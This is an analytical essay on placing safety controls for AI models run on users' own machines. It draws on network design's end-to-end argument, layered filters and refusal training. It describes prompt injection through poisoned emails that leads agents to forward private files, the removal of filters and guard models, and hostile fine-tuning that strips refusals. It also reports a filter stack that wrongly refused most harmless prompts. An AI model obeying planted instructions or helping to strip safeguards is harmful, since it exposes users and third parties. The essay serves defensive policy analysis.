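# Where to put safety controls when AI models run on users' own machines

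## What changes when a model runs on the user's own machine

Local inference means running a trained AI model on hardware that the user or their organisation controls, without sending requests to the company that developed the model. Hosted models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are more familiar. They run in data centres, and people reach them through a website or an app. A model is a large file of numbers, called weights, which are set during training and used to turn a prompt into an answer. Hosted providers keep this file private. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, and whoever has the file can run, copy and change it.

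People have ordinary reasons to run models locally. *AI Goes Off the Grid* (Sokhansanj, 2025) describes researchers who used local models to anonymise radiology reports and lawyers who fear that a cloud provider's logs could cause a client to lose legal privilege. Local use can also save fees, and it works without a connection. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), adds that a provider cannot change or retire a model that someone already runs. This is a disadvantage for safety, because the developer cannot fix or recall the model either.

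### One request, two routes

The programmer who wrote a few hundred lines of code might paste them into a model and ask it to find the security holes. A thief might make the same request, word for word.

With a hosted model, the user first signs in, which gives the provider an identity, a history and an account it can suspend. The provider's servers then receive the request, and the provider can log it and compare it with the account's earlier requests. A guard model, a separate classifier that checks prompts or outputs and can block them, may screen the request. If the request passes, the main model answers or declines, depending on what it was trained to refuse, and a guard model can check the answer before it is sent. When users find a way around a filter, the provider can change the filter for everyone at once, and it can withdraw a model that proves too dangerous.

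To run a model locally, the user downloads its weights once, from any site that hosts a copy. A program called the runtime loads the weights into memory, passes the prompt to the model and returns the output. The prompt and output stay on the user's machine, so the model's developer doesn't see them, and the model works without a network connection.

| Control | Hosted model | Open-weight model run locally |
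|---|---|---|
| Accounts and bans | The provider admits or suspends each user | Gone: the model runs for whoever holds the file |
| Logging and monitoring | The provider can review requests across accounts and over time | Gone for the developer; the machine's owner may keep logs |
| Filters on prompts and answers | Run on the provider's servers | Optional: the owner decides whether to run one |
| Trained refusals | Sit in weights that the user cannot reach | Still in the weights, which the user can now alter |
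| Safeguard updates | Reach every user at once | Reach only those who choose to install them |
| Withdrawal | The provider switches the model off | The developer can close its own download page; copies remain |

Refusals are the only safeguard that comes with the model file, and AISI's evaluators found that anyone with the file can often undo them easily. AISI describes the loss of the other safeguards as permanent once the weights are public.

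The controls in the left-hand column do not always work. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting a model in use, and found that fifteen already have a commercial technical basis in production at a major provider. The ratings hold only if the deployer (the party that runs the model for others) cooperates and the user has low to medium capability. One person assigned the ratings, and a second rater who checked seven of them agreed exactly on five. Ansari's division of roles into developer, deployer, end user and fine-tuner (someone who trains the model further) is more useful here than the count. A hosted service keeps these roles separate, but on a home computer one person can be the deployer, the end user and the fine-tuner. A control that relies on one of them to restrain another then fails.

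### The layers where a control can sit

A local model still needs other software and hardware, and someone could put a control in each piece. These pieces are easiest to see when the model is an agent, meaning it acts through software tools, and its user asks it to do something like find an invoice in the mailbox and pay it.

The weights determine what the model does next. Controls at this layer come from training, which can teach the model to decline certain requests or leave certain knowledge out. The runtime passes the prompt to the model and returns its output. In an agent, the runtime or the software around it also turns that output into actions, so a filter or a permission check can go there. The operating system controls whether the program can open the mailbox. The device hardware beneath it does the arithmetic, and some chips can also check which software the machine has started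 or isolate part of the memory. The last layer is the network and outside services, here the mail company and the bank, which receive what the agent sends.

On phones, the middle of this stack has many layers, which *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences for mobile AI, traces from the operating system and the AI runtime down to memory and trusted execution environments (protected areas of the hardware). A company that ships its model to phones no longer controls the environment where the model runs, so it must protect the weights from theft and tampering in every form they take on the device, both in storage and in memory.

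For safety purposes, the layers differ in who can set, change or switch off a control there. The owner of a personal computer can replace the weights and the runtime in an afternoon, and often the operating system too. The bank owns its computers, so it can refuse a payment whatever the laptop's owner has done to the model, though it sees only the payment and never the prompt. Network engineers have long debated a similar division of labour in terms of the end-to-end argument, the principle that some functions can be completed correctly only with the help of the applications at the ends of a communication system.

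### Three settings that all get called local

Some vendors build small models into phones and computers, so the model runs on the user's device but the vendor remains involved. Examples include Apple's Foundation Models, Google's Gemini Nano on Android and Microsoft's Recall, which captures and indexes snapshots of the user's screen. Chung and Badhe (2026), who both work at Google, audited these products from the companies' public documents in *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary*. They argue that running a model locally determines only where the computation happens. The platform provider still supplies the defaults and updates, and its software selects which of the user's data the model receives, authorises actions and may send some requests to a cloud. The vendor therefore keeps a hosted provider's power to issue updates and much of its power to set rules.

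People who worry about local AI usually have in mind an open-weight model on a personal machine. Memory limits the size of the model such a machine can run. In August 2025 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, calculated that limit for Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card that anyone can buy in a shop. The card has 32 gigabytes of memory, or just under 30 in the binary units that computers use. Overhead takes about 2 of those 30, and the model's working memory for a conversation of some 8,000 tokens (fragments of words) takes 6.6. The rest can hold the model's weights, or parameters, which are the numbers in its file. Compressed to roughly four bits each, they take up 0.54 bytes per parameter, so about 40 billion fit. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) puts the card's price at $2,000, against more than $25,000 for the H100, a data-centre chip.

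The largest open-weight models do not fit on a user's own machine. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechInformed. At Epoch AI's rate of compression, the weights alone would fill about 1.5 terabytes, equal to the memory of nearly fifty gaming cards. Such a model runs on a rented or company-owned server, where someone other than the user may control it. An employer, for example, can log and filter what its staff ask. Sokhansanj observes that data centres are easier to oversee than home computers because they require investment and a physical presence. Governments could also ask firms that rent out servers to identify their customers. Ansari thinks this idea, developed for the few large customers who train models, carries over to the use of models, but warns that it would then have to handle a very large number of small,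 often automated requests. Moonshot relies partly on its licence, which requires businesses above a certain size to sign a separate agreement if they sell access to Kimi K3 but exempts purely internal use.

### Three people a control may face

Ordinary users leave default settings in place and do not try to defeat controls. For example, if a runtime ships with a guard model switched on and a distressed teenager asks the local model about ways to self-harm, the guard model can block the answer and show a helpline instead. It will not stop a determined user, who will spend effort or money to remove a control, because the guard model is just another program on that user's own machine.

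A control can also hinder a determined user without protecting an ordinary one. If someone writes ten thousand fraudulent emails with a local model, a mail company can still cap the number of messages their account sends, because the cap runs on the company's computers. The same cap does nothing for an ordinary user to whom the model gives a wrong drug dose, because that answer never leaves the laptop.

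An outside attacker tries to turn a user's local model or agent against that user. Chung and Badhe list the places where the attacker can plant instructions: documents, web pages, emails, calendar fields and screenshots. An agent that reads a poisoned email might then forward private files to a stranger. A dialogue box that asks the user before anything leaves the machine can prevent this, if the user reads it. A user who wants to send the files can approve the transfer with one click. But a user under attack wants the control to work, so protecting the machine doesn't require locking the user out of it.

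Calling a model simply "safe" or "unsafe" can hide differences in how it handles each of these threats. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and found that its safeguards allowed it to help develop software exploits, so they may not stop a determined user. But the model appeared potentially more robust against agent hijacking, the outside attacker's method, than other Chinese models CAISI had tested.

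### How far local models trail the best hosted ones

These changes matter mainly because local models are capable. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that a single top gaming graphics card could run models that matched the best models available 6 to 12 months earlier. The lag was 7.4 months on GPQA-Diamond and 7.3 on MMLU-Pro, two tests of knowledge and reasoning; 6.3 on a composite index; and 12.4 on LM Arena, where people vote for the answer they prefer. Developers of small models often tune them to well-known tests, so the lag in everyday use may be longer.

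In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. This lag is shorter than the August figure, but the difference doesn't show that home computers had caught up. The August figure covers only models that fit on a single card, while the May figure covers open models of any size, including those that need a server. The methods also differ. For August, Epoch AI drew a trend line through the top scores in each group and measured the distance between the lines. For May, it took each day from 1 January to 28 May, found the best open model available, and looked back for the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. Under a more demanding test, which requires the open model to score strictly higher, the lag is six months instead of four. The fair comparison for the May figure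 is Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate of three months, which also covers models of any size. This comparison suggests that the gap had widened slightly, if it had changed at all.

Newer estimates are mostly similar. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months, based on how long a task models can complete. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that on 3 December the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a closed model released 93 days earlier. The leading American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November. The lag grows daily until someone releases a better open model, so estimates differ partly because they were made at different times. The choice of test matters more. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared 17 benchmarks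 and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public ones but 8 to 10 months on those with private questions. All of these estimates exclude models that the labs have built but not released.

The newest evidence for a single machine shows how much local models have improved, but not how far they lag behind frontier models. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) held the hardware constant at a MacBook Pro with 128 gigabytes of memory. The best open model it could run scored 10 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in May 2024 and 47 in May 2026. Qwen3.6 27B scored 46 and takes up only 15 gigabytes, so it would fit on Epoch AI's gaming card. The scores come from uncompressed versions run on servers, and compressing such a model for home use typically lowers its score by one to three points.

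A model's general ability is a poor guide to any particular danger, and governments have measured cyberattack skills most closely. In July 2026 AISI reported that leading open models trailed the closed frontier by 4 to 7 months on these skills, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. The 4-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2, released in June, matched closed models from February. The 7-month figure comes from simulated networks that the model must break into step by step, where GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model from the previous November. AISI trusts the second comparison less because it used fewer tests. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) based its October estimate on a different index and a newer model, so the gap may no longer be closing.

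A lag measured in months can also mean a large difference in capability. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5. However, the testers had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability, and the public versions run with those safeguards on. A determined user therefore chooses between a stronger model that may block the request and a weaker one that will attempt it, such as Kimi K3 or the later GLM-5.3. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it in these tests, and *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), written by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues for the rival developer Anthropic, describes GLM-5.3 as released without meaningful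 safeguards.

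## The end-to-end argument and how it applies to AI safeguards

Network designers have argued since the early 1980s about which jobs in a layered system belong in the network itself, meaning the shared cables and switching computers, and which belong in the programs on the computers at either end. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) gave the answer that most later writers start from, the end-to-end argument. According to this argument, when a job needs the help of the applications at the ends, the network cannot finish it alone, though it may do part of it to improve performance.

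The end-to-end argument was originally about damaged files, not AI misuse. It needs some changes before it applies to local models, because most of the original examples assume that the people at both ends want the function to work.

### Careful file transfer

Suppose someone wants to move a file from the disk of computer A to the disk of computer B without damage. A program on A reads the file and hands it to the communication software, which splits it into packets. The network carries the packets to B, where the other half of the program puts the file back together and writes it to disk. Saltzer and colleagues listed five threats to the file along the way:

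1. The disk hardware develops a fault, so A reads wrong data from a file it once stored correctly.
2. The file system, the transfer program or the communication software makes a mistake while copying the data, on either computer.
3. The processor or memory of either computer has a momentary error during the copying.
4. The network loses a packet, changes its contents or delivers it twice.
5. Either computer crashes partway through.

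Strengthening every step, for example by doing everything three times, is wasteful when failures are rare. It also leaves the risk of software mistakes, because every program on the path would have to be correct, including programs that other people wrote.

Saltzer and colleagues preferred a single check at the end. A stores a checksum with the file, a short number calculated from the file's contents that will almost certainly change if the contents change. Once B has written its copy to disk, it reads the copy back, recalculates the checksum and sends the result to A. If the two numbers match, the transfer is complete; otherwise, the program starts again. B has to read the file back from disk because a checksum calculated as the packets came in would miss any damage that occurred while B was writing the file.

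Now suppose the network's owners spend heavily to ensure that it never loses or alters a packet. The disks, memory and software can still damage the file, so the program still needs its checksum, which would have caught the network's errors anyway. The spending therefore reduces retries but doesn't make the file transfer any more correct.

Programmers at MIT learned by accident that checking data on each hop of a network does not ensure that it arrives intact. The system there linked several local networks through gateways, computers that pass packets from one network to the next, and used a checksum to protect each packet on every hop. Programmers who knew about the checksum assumed that the network was reliable, but packets were unprotected while they sat in a gateway's memory. One gateway developed a fault that swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes. The source files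 of an operating system passed through it repeatedly, and some were corrupted. Their owners had to find the errors by comparing the files with old listings by hand.

The packet checksum worked as designed, but the programmers had misjudged how much of the path it covered. People who install AI safeguards can make the same mistake. For instance, a filter that screens everything a user types doesn't protect against instructions that an attacker hides in an email if the agent opens the email without passing it through the filter.

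### What an imperfect lower layer adds

The network still has a useful role. Saltzer and colleagues considered a network that drops one packet in every hundred. If losses are independent, all 100 packets of a file arrive with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A program that resends the whole file after every failure would need 2.7 tries on average. For a file of 1,000 packets, it would need more than 23,000.

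If the network resends each lost packet once, the loss rate falls to one in 10,000. The 100-packet file then arrives whole 99% of the time, and the 1,000-packet file 90% of the time. This simple, imperfect measure makes the system usable, though the receiver still relies on the final checksum to determine whether the file is correct.

How much effort to spend on the lower layer therefore depends on how efficiently it can do the job. Saltzer and colleagues gave two reasons why it may be less efficient than the application. The function adds overhead for everyone who uses the layer, including those who don't need it, and the layer may have less information than the application does. Both apply to AI. A limit built into a graphics chip would burden people who only play games, and the chip does arithmetic without any record of what the numbers mean.

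The example also shows why a removable safeguard can be worth having. If a model declines most harmful requests from ordinary users, the other controls have fewer to catch. But packet loss is more or less random, whereas someone determined to misuse a model searches for a filter's gaps and reuses any they find. The filter's average failure rate is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work against them.

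The ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, returned a receipt whenever it delivered a message. Applications found little use for these receipts because a sender wants to know whether the other computer acted on the message, and that computer may crash before it does. Developers who count how often a model refuses harmful prompts face a similar problem, because a user may do the harm another way after a refusal. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) likewise warns that refusals alone do not guarantee safety.

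### Finding the ends

The end-to-end argument became so influential that people often applied it as dogma, as Moors (2002) complained in *A critical review of "End-to-end arguments in system design"*. Two passages that complicate this dogmatic reading matter a great deal for AI.

Saltzer and colleagues warned that the ends must be identified with care. In a phone call over a packet network, the ends are the two people talking, and the telephones are only equipment between them. If the network holds up the sound while it resends damaged packets, the delay disrupts the conversation. It is better to let the damage through, since the listener can ask the speaker to repeat a sentence. For a recorded voice message, correcting errors inside the network does help, because the listener cannot ask for a repeat and will not notice a short delay in storing the message. Saltzer and colleagues concluded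 that their argument is a guideline for analysing an application and "not an absolute rule".

With an AI model, who counts as the ends depends on the harm. When someone asks a local model for a drug dose and takes what it recommends, that person is at both ends. When a fraudster uses the model to write an email, the ends are the fraudster and the recipient, and the model is equipment between them, like a telephone. The victim may never have used an AI model and has no say in how this one runs. If an attacker hijacks an agent through a poisoned web page, the victim is the model's user.

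In the other passage, Saltzer and colleagues argued that applications should encrypt their own data, because an application can then manage its own keys, its data never travels unprotected, and it must check that messages are authentic in any case. They added that a network may also need to encrypt all traffic automatically, to make sure that "a misbehaving user or application program" does not deliberately send out information that should stay inside. This encryption can be crude, with every computer sharing one key. A system may need both, because neither kind of encryption serves the other's purpose.

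Here the network acts against the person at the endpoint, as do safeguards against misuse. Someone sending a file wants to know if the checksum fails, so they have good reason to leave the check running, but a fraudster has good reason to switch off a filter that blocks their request. The end-to-end argument places a function with the people who need it to work, and in a case of misuse those people are elsewhere. The argument therefore doesn't show that misuse controls belong on the user's machine just because that machine is an endpoint.

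Protection against outside attackers fits the original argument much better because users want it to work, so their own machine is a sensible place for it.

### When the ends do not trust each other

Clark, who co-wrote the original paper, returned to the problem after the public had moved onto the internet. In *Rethinking the design of the Internet*, Blumenthal and Clark (2001) observed that the early examples assumed the endpoints would cooperate willingly, and that this assumption was becoming less reliable. Some users sent spam or attacked other computers. Governments, employers and copyright holders wanted to intervene in communications between people who trusted each other. The end-to-end argument gave designers no obvious way to reason about these third parties. Earlier proposals for adding functions to the network had aimed to help applications, but the new ones were "as likely to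 be hostile as helpful", because many were meant to block something.

Multiplayer games gave an early example of the difficulty. Some players cheat by modifying the game software on their own computers. Designers can add cheat detection to every player's copy, but cheaters can modify that too. Designers can instead route the game through a central server and check for cheating there. A company that releases an open-weight model doesn't have this second option, because users can run the model without connecting to a company server.

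Blumenthal and Clark also asked when changing the software on the user's machine is good enough, and compared three cases. Browser makers could build in a function that records taxable purchases. Some people would use modified browsers to avoid it, but a government could outlaw those browsers, estimate the lost revenue and decide whether to accept the loss. Browsers could also refuse to show pornography unless an adult had authorised it. Some teenagers would get around the block, and society would have to decide whether to accept that. Changing the software would not be good enough for eavesdropping on terrorists, because nobody can compel a suspect to use software that complies with the law, and intercepting most conversations is of little use to the police if the suspects encrypt the one that matters.

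The three cases differ in how much damage the few who escape the control can do. Uncollected tax grows roughly in line with the number of evaders, so a control that a few people evade still brings in most of the tax. But a single terrorist conversation can matter more than all the others combined. Local AI involves both kinds of risk. A default filter that keeps most distressed teenagers away from instructions for self-harm does a great deal of good, even if some switch it off. The same filter is much less useful against people who want help with a cyberattack on a hospital, because the few who make the effort to remove it are probably the most dangerous.

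Blumenthal and Clark counted the law among the possible controls, as a way of moving a function out of both the network and the application. They noted that an engineer can examine a technical mechanism and predict what it will do, whereas a court usually acts after the harm, although the threat of punishment may deter some people beforehand.

Moors approached the same problem by asking who is responsible for a function and how far that party can trust others to carry it out. Armed forces, for example, like to buy ordinary commercial computers but cannot be sure that those computers will keep data secret. They often encrypt the links between the machines so that security does not depend on the machines themselves.

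Congestion is a closer parallel to misuse. When too much traffic enters a network, the internet relies mainly on senders' computers to slow down, which they do when packets go missing. Moors thought it naive to expect commercial users to give up speed for everyone's benefit, and argued that the network should enforce the limit because it is responsible for the result. A person who misuses an AI model also gains by ignoring a restraint that benefits other people. Yet the internet of 2002, as Moors described it, ran mainly on restraint at the endpoints. This was probably because few people rewrite the communication software that comes with their computer, and defaults can last a long time when most users have no strong wish to change them.

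### From end-to-end to trust-to-trust

In a later paper, *The end-to-end argument and application design*, Clark and Blumenthal proposed replacing "end-to-end" with "trust-to-trust". In their version, a function belongs wherever an application can be "trusted to do its job", and its users decide whom to trust. The computer's location matters only to the extent that it affects that trust.

Mail companies usually filter spam on their servers, between the sender and the recipient. A server can compare mail going to many recipients and recognise a mass mailing that would look harmless in a single inbox. It can also stop a virus before it reaches a computer with an unrepaired weakness. The recipient wants this filtering and has chosen a mail company to do it. Clark and Blumenthal therefore suggest treating the recipient and the servers the recipient trusts as one end, even though filtering in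 the middle of the route looks like a breach of the original principle.

The copyright industry pressed hardware makers to build what it called "trusted systems", devices that stop their owners from doing certain things with music or films. Clark and Blumenthal asked, "trusted by whom?" A record company could trust such a device to protect its music, but the device worked against its owner's interests. Regulators and developers face the same question when they propose client-side scanning (checking content on the user's device instead of on a server) or attestation (a signed statement from hardware about which software a machine is running).

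Employees often have no choice about whom to trust. An employer may require staff to use the company's mail server, which Clark and Blumenthal call mandatory delegation. Some employees are comfortable with this and others fear surveillance, but none can change the server's rules. Computer security similarly distinguishes discretionary controls, which a user sets, from mandatory controls, which an administrator sets. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own server and filters what staff ask has imposed a mandatory control on them, but the company can still change or remove the filter.

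Clark and Blumenthal regard people's growing inability to trust their own computers as the most serious threat to the end-to-end argument. They list spyware alongside rights holders' devices because both shift control away from the user. This is a real objection to locking down personal computers for AI safety. A machine controlled by someone other than its owner may be harder to misuse, but the owner has less reason to rely on it for anything else.

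Their preference for leaving trust decisions to the user also leads to different answers when users have opposed interests. As they put it, "one actor's end is another actor's middle". A fraudster trusts a local model without filters, while the fraudster's target trusts a mail company and a bank, so those companies are the natural places to defend the target. Putting misuse controls in outside services is therefore consistent with the end-to-end argument, provided that the analysis starts from the person who could be harmed.

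### Three questions for any control

This debate raises three questions about a proposed AI safeguard at any layer. Does the control have enough information to judge harm? Whose interests does it serve? Can the person it constrains remove it?

Saltzer and colleagues were originally concerned with information, and wanted functions to sit where someone understands what the application needs. No filter, however accurate, can tell a programmer from a thief who pastes in the same code with the same request, because they differ in who owns the code. A bank never sees the prompt, but it may have years of account history to judge a payment by.

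There is also a mathematical limit on what a filter can judge. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* considers models that can produce any finite string of text. It proves that a program can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one if and only if some algorithm can decide whether any given output breaks the policy. A simple search can perfectly enforce "Never print this phone number", read literally. But no filter can perfectly enforce "Never write a program that would delete a file when someone runs it", because no algorithm can work out in general what an arbitrary program will eventually do. The proof rules out a general guarantee of perfect filtering, but it doesn't show how often a particular filter fails in practice, which has to be measured.

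The question about interests follows from trust-to-trust. A control lasts longer when its operator loses something if it fails. A bank that must refund fraud victims has a reason to maintain its fraud checks, while a company that distributes a runtime may lose users if refusals annoy them. An operator's interests can also differ from those of its users. For example, an employer's filter may protect the employer from embarrassment without helping the staff.

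Whether a control can be removed matters most once the model runs on the user's own machine. Ansari argues that anyone who trains a model further can strip out the controls inside it, whereas controls on an outside platform can persist. In *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem*, Tran, Dhesi and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that an agent cannot reliably block its own leaks, because it would be enforcing limits on itself.

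Four familiar controls give quite different answers:

| Control | Information available | Interests served | Can the constrained person remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals trained into an open-weight model | The prompt and anything else the model reads | The developer's, and often the user's | Yes |
| Guard model in a home computer's runtime | Prompts and outputs | Those of the machine's owner | Yes, if they own the machine |
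| Employer's filter on a company server | Prompts, outputs and who sent them | The employer's | Staff cannot; the employer can |
| Bank's check on payments | Recipient, amount and account history | The bank's and its customers' | No |

On a personal machine, the owner can remove any control that has access to the prompt. The bank's check runs outside the machine, where the owner can't remove it, but it covers only payments. Moving a control farther from the machine makes it harder to remove but usually leaves it with less information, so no single layer suits every harm.

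### Is safety a property of the model?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that the information problem alone should move most defences out of the model. They write mainly about misuse, and their best example is phishing, in which a criminal emails someone to trick them into opening a malicious link or attachment. The email may say only that a project has an urgent deadline and that the details are attached. The model sees this ordinary text but never the malicious attachment, so it can't refuse every phishing email without refusing to write emails altogether.

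Narayanan and Kapoor found the same pattern in other fields. Most questions a bioterrorist would ask a model are about synthetic biology in general, so a model that could never help a bioterrorist would have to refuse ordinary bioengineers too. A propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of real news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research in which true but misleading social media posts increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones did. A model that never produced a falsehood could still have helped with the more damaging posts.

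They concluded that defences against misuse should mainly be placed where attackers use a model's output. For example, email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses work against phishing whether a person or a machine wrote the message. More recently, Jeffrey Snover, a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, has similarly argued that people wrongly treat AI as a whole system when it is one component of a system (Berkman Klein Center, 2026).

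Narayanan and Kapoor allowed exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful regardless of the user's intent, so a model can refuse to make them without further context. Developers may also decide to block all nude images, because losing the harmless ones would harm society much less than losing email would. They wrote that developers can try to enforce that choice in the model, "at least for closed models". That qualification matters for local inference because a user who alters the weights can remove a refusal, even one based on good information.

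The best reply is to accept much of this but reject the blanket conclusion. In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) argues that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the surrounding system or the setting where people use it, and that choosing between them takes judgement in each case. Local models provide good examples to support this view. If a local model gives a wrong drug dose, its answer never passes through an outside service, so only the model or a filter beside it can prevent the mistake. The user could remove the safeguard, but this hardly matters because they have no wish to.

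Agents have also weakened the claim that models lack context. Narayanan and Kapoor were thinking of a model that writes one email and has no other information. An agent may find the target, write the message, prepare the attachment and use the stolen password, and by then its context includes most of the crime. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor wanted testers to watch for AI systems that automated a whole attack. By 2026 the British and American institutes were measuring how many steps of a simulated network attack an open-weight model could complete. A model with that much context has better grounds for refusing, although an attacker can still divide the work so that each part looks innocent.

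Their judgement about open models also needs updating. They cited earlier work in which they and others found that open models added little risk in automated vulnerability detection beyond that of existing tools. That finding was based on much weaker models, so it may not hold for those of 2026. Their method, which compares the added risk of a release with existing dangers and defences, is still a sensible way to reassess the risk.

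The advice to look beyond the model holds up well for determined users of a local model, especially because they can remove its safeguards. Even a model with perfect judgement about harm would give little protection against someone who can retrain it. For ordinary users, Cullen's argument is more convincing.

### What stacking controls can achieve

Every control has gaps, so developers usually combine several, which engineers call defence in depth. They often picture the layers as slices of Swiss cheese, where a hazard gets through only if the holes line up. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues that this is better than searching for one extremely dependable technique, because no single technique guarantees enough safety.

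Using several filters is appealing because their miss rates can multiply. If a local system has three filters that each miss 10% of harmful requests, and their mistakes are independent, only 0.1% of harmful requests get past all three.

| Who makes the request | Filters still running | Harmful requests that get through |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary user | Three | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% |
| A user who removes two filters | One | 10% |
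| A user who removes all three | None | 100% |

If a developer advertises the 0.1% figure, it is accurate for people who don't change the settings, but the rate is a hundred times higher for someone who removes two filters.

Even the ordinary user's figure depends on independence, which often fails. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact formula for two safeguards that judge the same input. If they miss harmful requests with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

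P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Two filters that each miss 10% of what they should catch will together miss 1% if their failures are uncorrelated. The combined miss rate rises to 4.9% at a correlation of 0.43, and to 10% if the filters always fail together, in which case the second filter adds nothing.

That middle value is realistic. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested controls that examine an agent's proposed action before it happens. Some were AI judges, chat models that read the action and gave a verdict, and one was a set of 174 fixed rules that searched the text for dangerous patterns. The test included 560 actions that a control should block. If their errors were independent, two judges that each missed 10.5% would together have missed 1.1%, but they missed 5.2%. The rules missed 13.4% alone but only 1.3% when combined with one judge, close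 to the 1.4% that independence predicts. By Yang's stricter measure, which counts passing a case to a human as a miss, two judges were equivalent to between 1.2 and 1.4 independent layers, and the rules plus a judge were equivalent to about two.

A control's accuracy on its own was a poor guide to how much it added to other controls. On the stricter measure, an extra pack of rules cut the rule set's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% but caught nothing that panels of three judges had missed. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of dangerous actions when used alone, yet it caught two or three of the actions each panel missed. The fixed rules missed 52.9% of dangerous actions in a set from fields they did not target. No attacker was adapting to the controls in these tests, so even the good result for rules plus a judge may not hold against an attacker who studies both.

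Using better models as judges may not make their mistakes more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they often give the same answer, and that more accurate models tend to make more similar errors. On one set of tests, two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong.

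Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards around two small, older models against attackers who adapted. On the main target, the safeguards were far from independent, in large part because some harmful answers were easy to obtain whichever safeguard was in place. One guard model cut the attack's success rate from 74% to 3%, while five of the other six safeguards made no measurable difference. A second kind of attack, with a thirtieth of the search budget, got past the same guard model 19% of the time. The strength of a safeguard therefore depends partly on the attack, and seven safeguards together can provide little more protection than one good one.

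Repeated attempts also weaken the protection that three working filters provide. If each attempt has an independent 0.1% chance of success, someone who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. On a local machine, no provider counts the failures, and the user can run attempts overnight.

Stacking filters makes it harder for harmful requests to get through, but it also blocks more harmless ones, because a single filter's mistake is enough to block a request. Three independent filters that each wrongly block 5% of harmless requests will together block about 14%. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment, the stack wrongly refused 83% of harmless test prompts, compared with the 60% predicted from the safeguards' separate error rates. Such frequent refusals give ordinary users a reason to switch the filters off, which would also remove their protection against harmful answers.

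Safety controls on a local machine are more likely to fail together because one owner controls them all than because they make similar errors. Three filters may come from different companies and fail on entirely different prompts, but if they all run in the same runtime, the owner can remove all three by replacing that program. Moving one filter into the operating system makes this take longer but doesn't stop a determined owner. A check that runs on a mail company's or a bank's computers keeps its 10% miss rate whatever the owner does to the local machine, as long as the harmful act has to pass through that company.

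## Training a model to refuse, and making the refusal hard to remove

Every copy of a model file includes the model's trained refusals, so every local user starts with them. But anyone who has the weights can also train the refusals away, and researchers have spent several years trying to make that harder.

### How developers train refusals

A language model first learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. At this stage it has no particular tendency to refuse requests. If a prompt asks for a scam email, the model continues the text in whatever way its training data makes likely. Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a much smaller set of chosen examples. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) names supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback as the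 two usual ways to produce refusals.

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer pairs harmful requests with suitable refusals. The training program calculates how likely the model currently is to give each refusal and turns this into a loss, a number that shrinks as the refusal becomes more likely:

L(θ) = −log p(refusal | request, θ)

Here θ stands for the weights, and p is the probability of the refusal under those weights. The program then adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Each adjustment is one step, usually based on a few dozen examples. After enough steps, the model also refuses similar requests that were not among the examples.

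In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a second model to predict which answer they would prefer. The main model then learns to give answers that the second model scores highly. Comparisons can teach finer distinctions than a list of refusals can. For instance, they can teach the model to answer a student's chemistry question properly but refuse a request for a nerve agent.

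Training changes the probability of a refusal by adjusting the same weights that the model uses to write poems or fix code, so the refusal works offline and needs no other program. Neither method adds a separate part that someone could remove.

### Why the owner can undo this training

Anyone who has a model's weights and a suitable computer can use fine-tuning to make refusals less likely, just as the developer used it to make them more likely. Refusal training leaves most of the model's knowledge in place, so they don't have to teach the model anything new. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reports that a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning have consistently been enough to undo even state-of-the-art safety training.

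Most people who want an unrestricted model don't need to modify one themselves, because they can download one whose safeguards someone else has already disabled. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned for this purpose.

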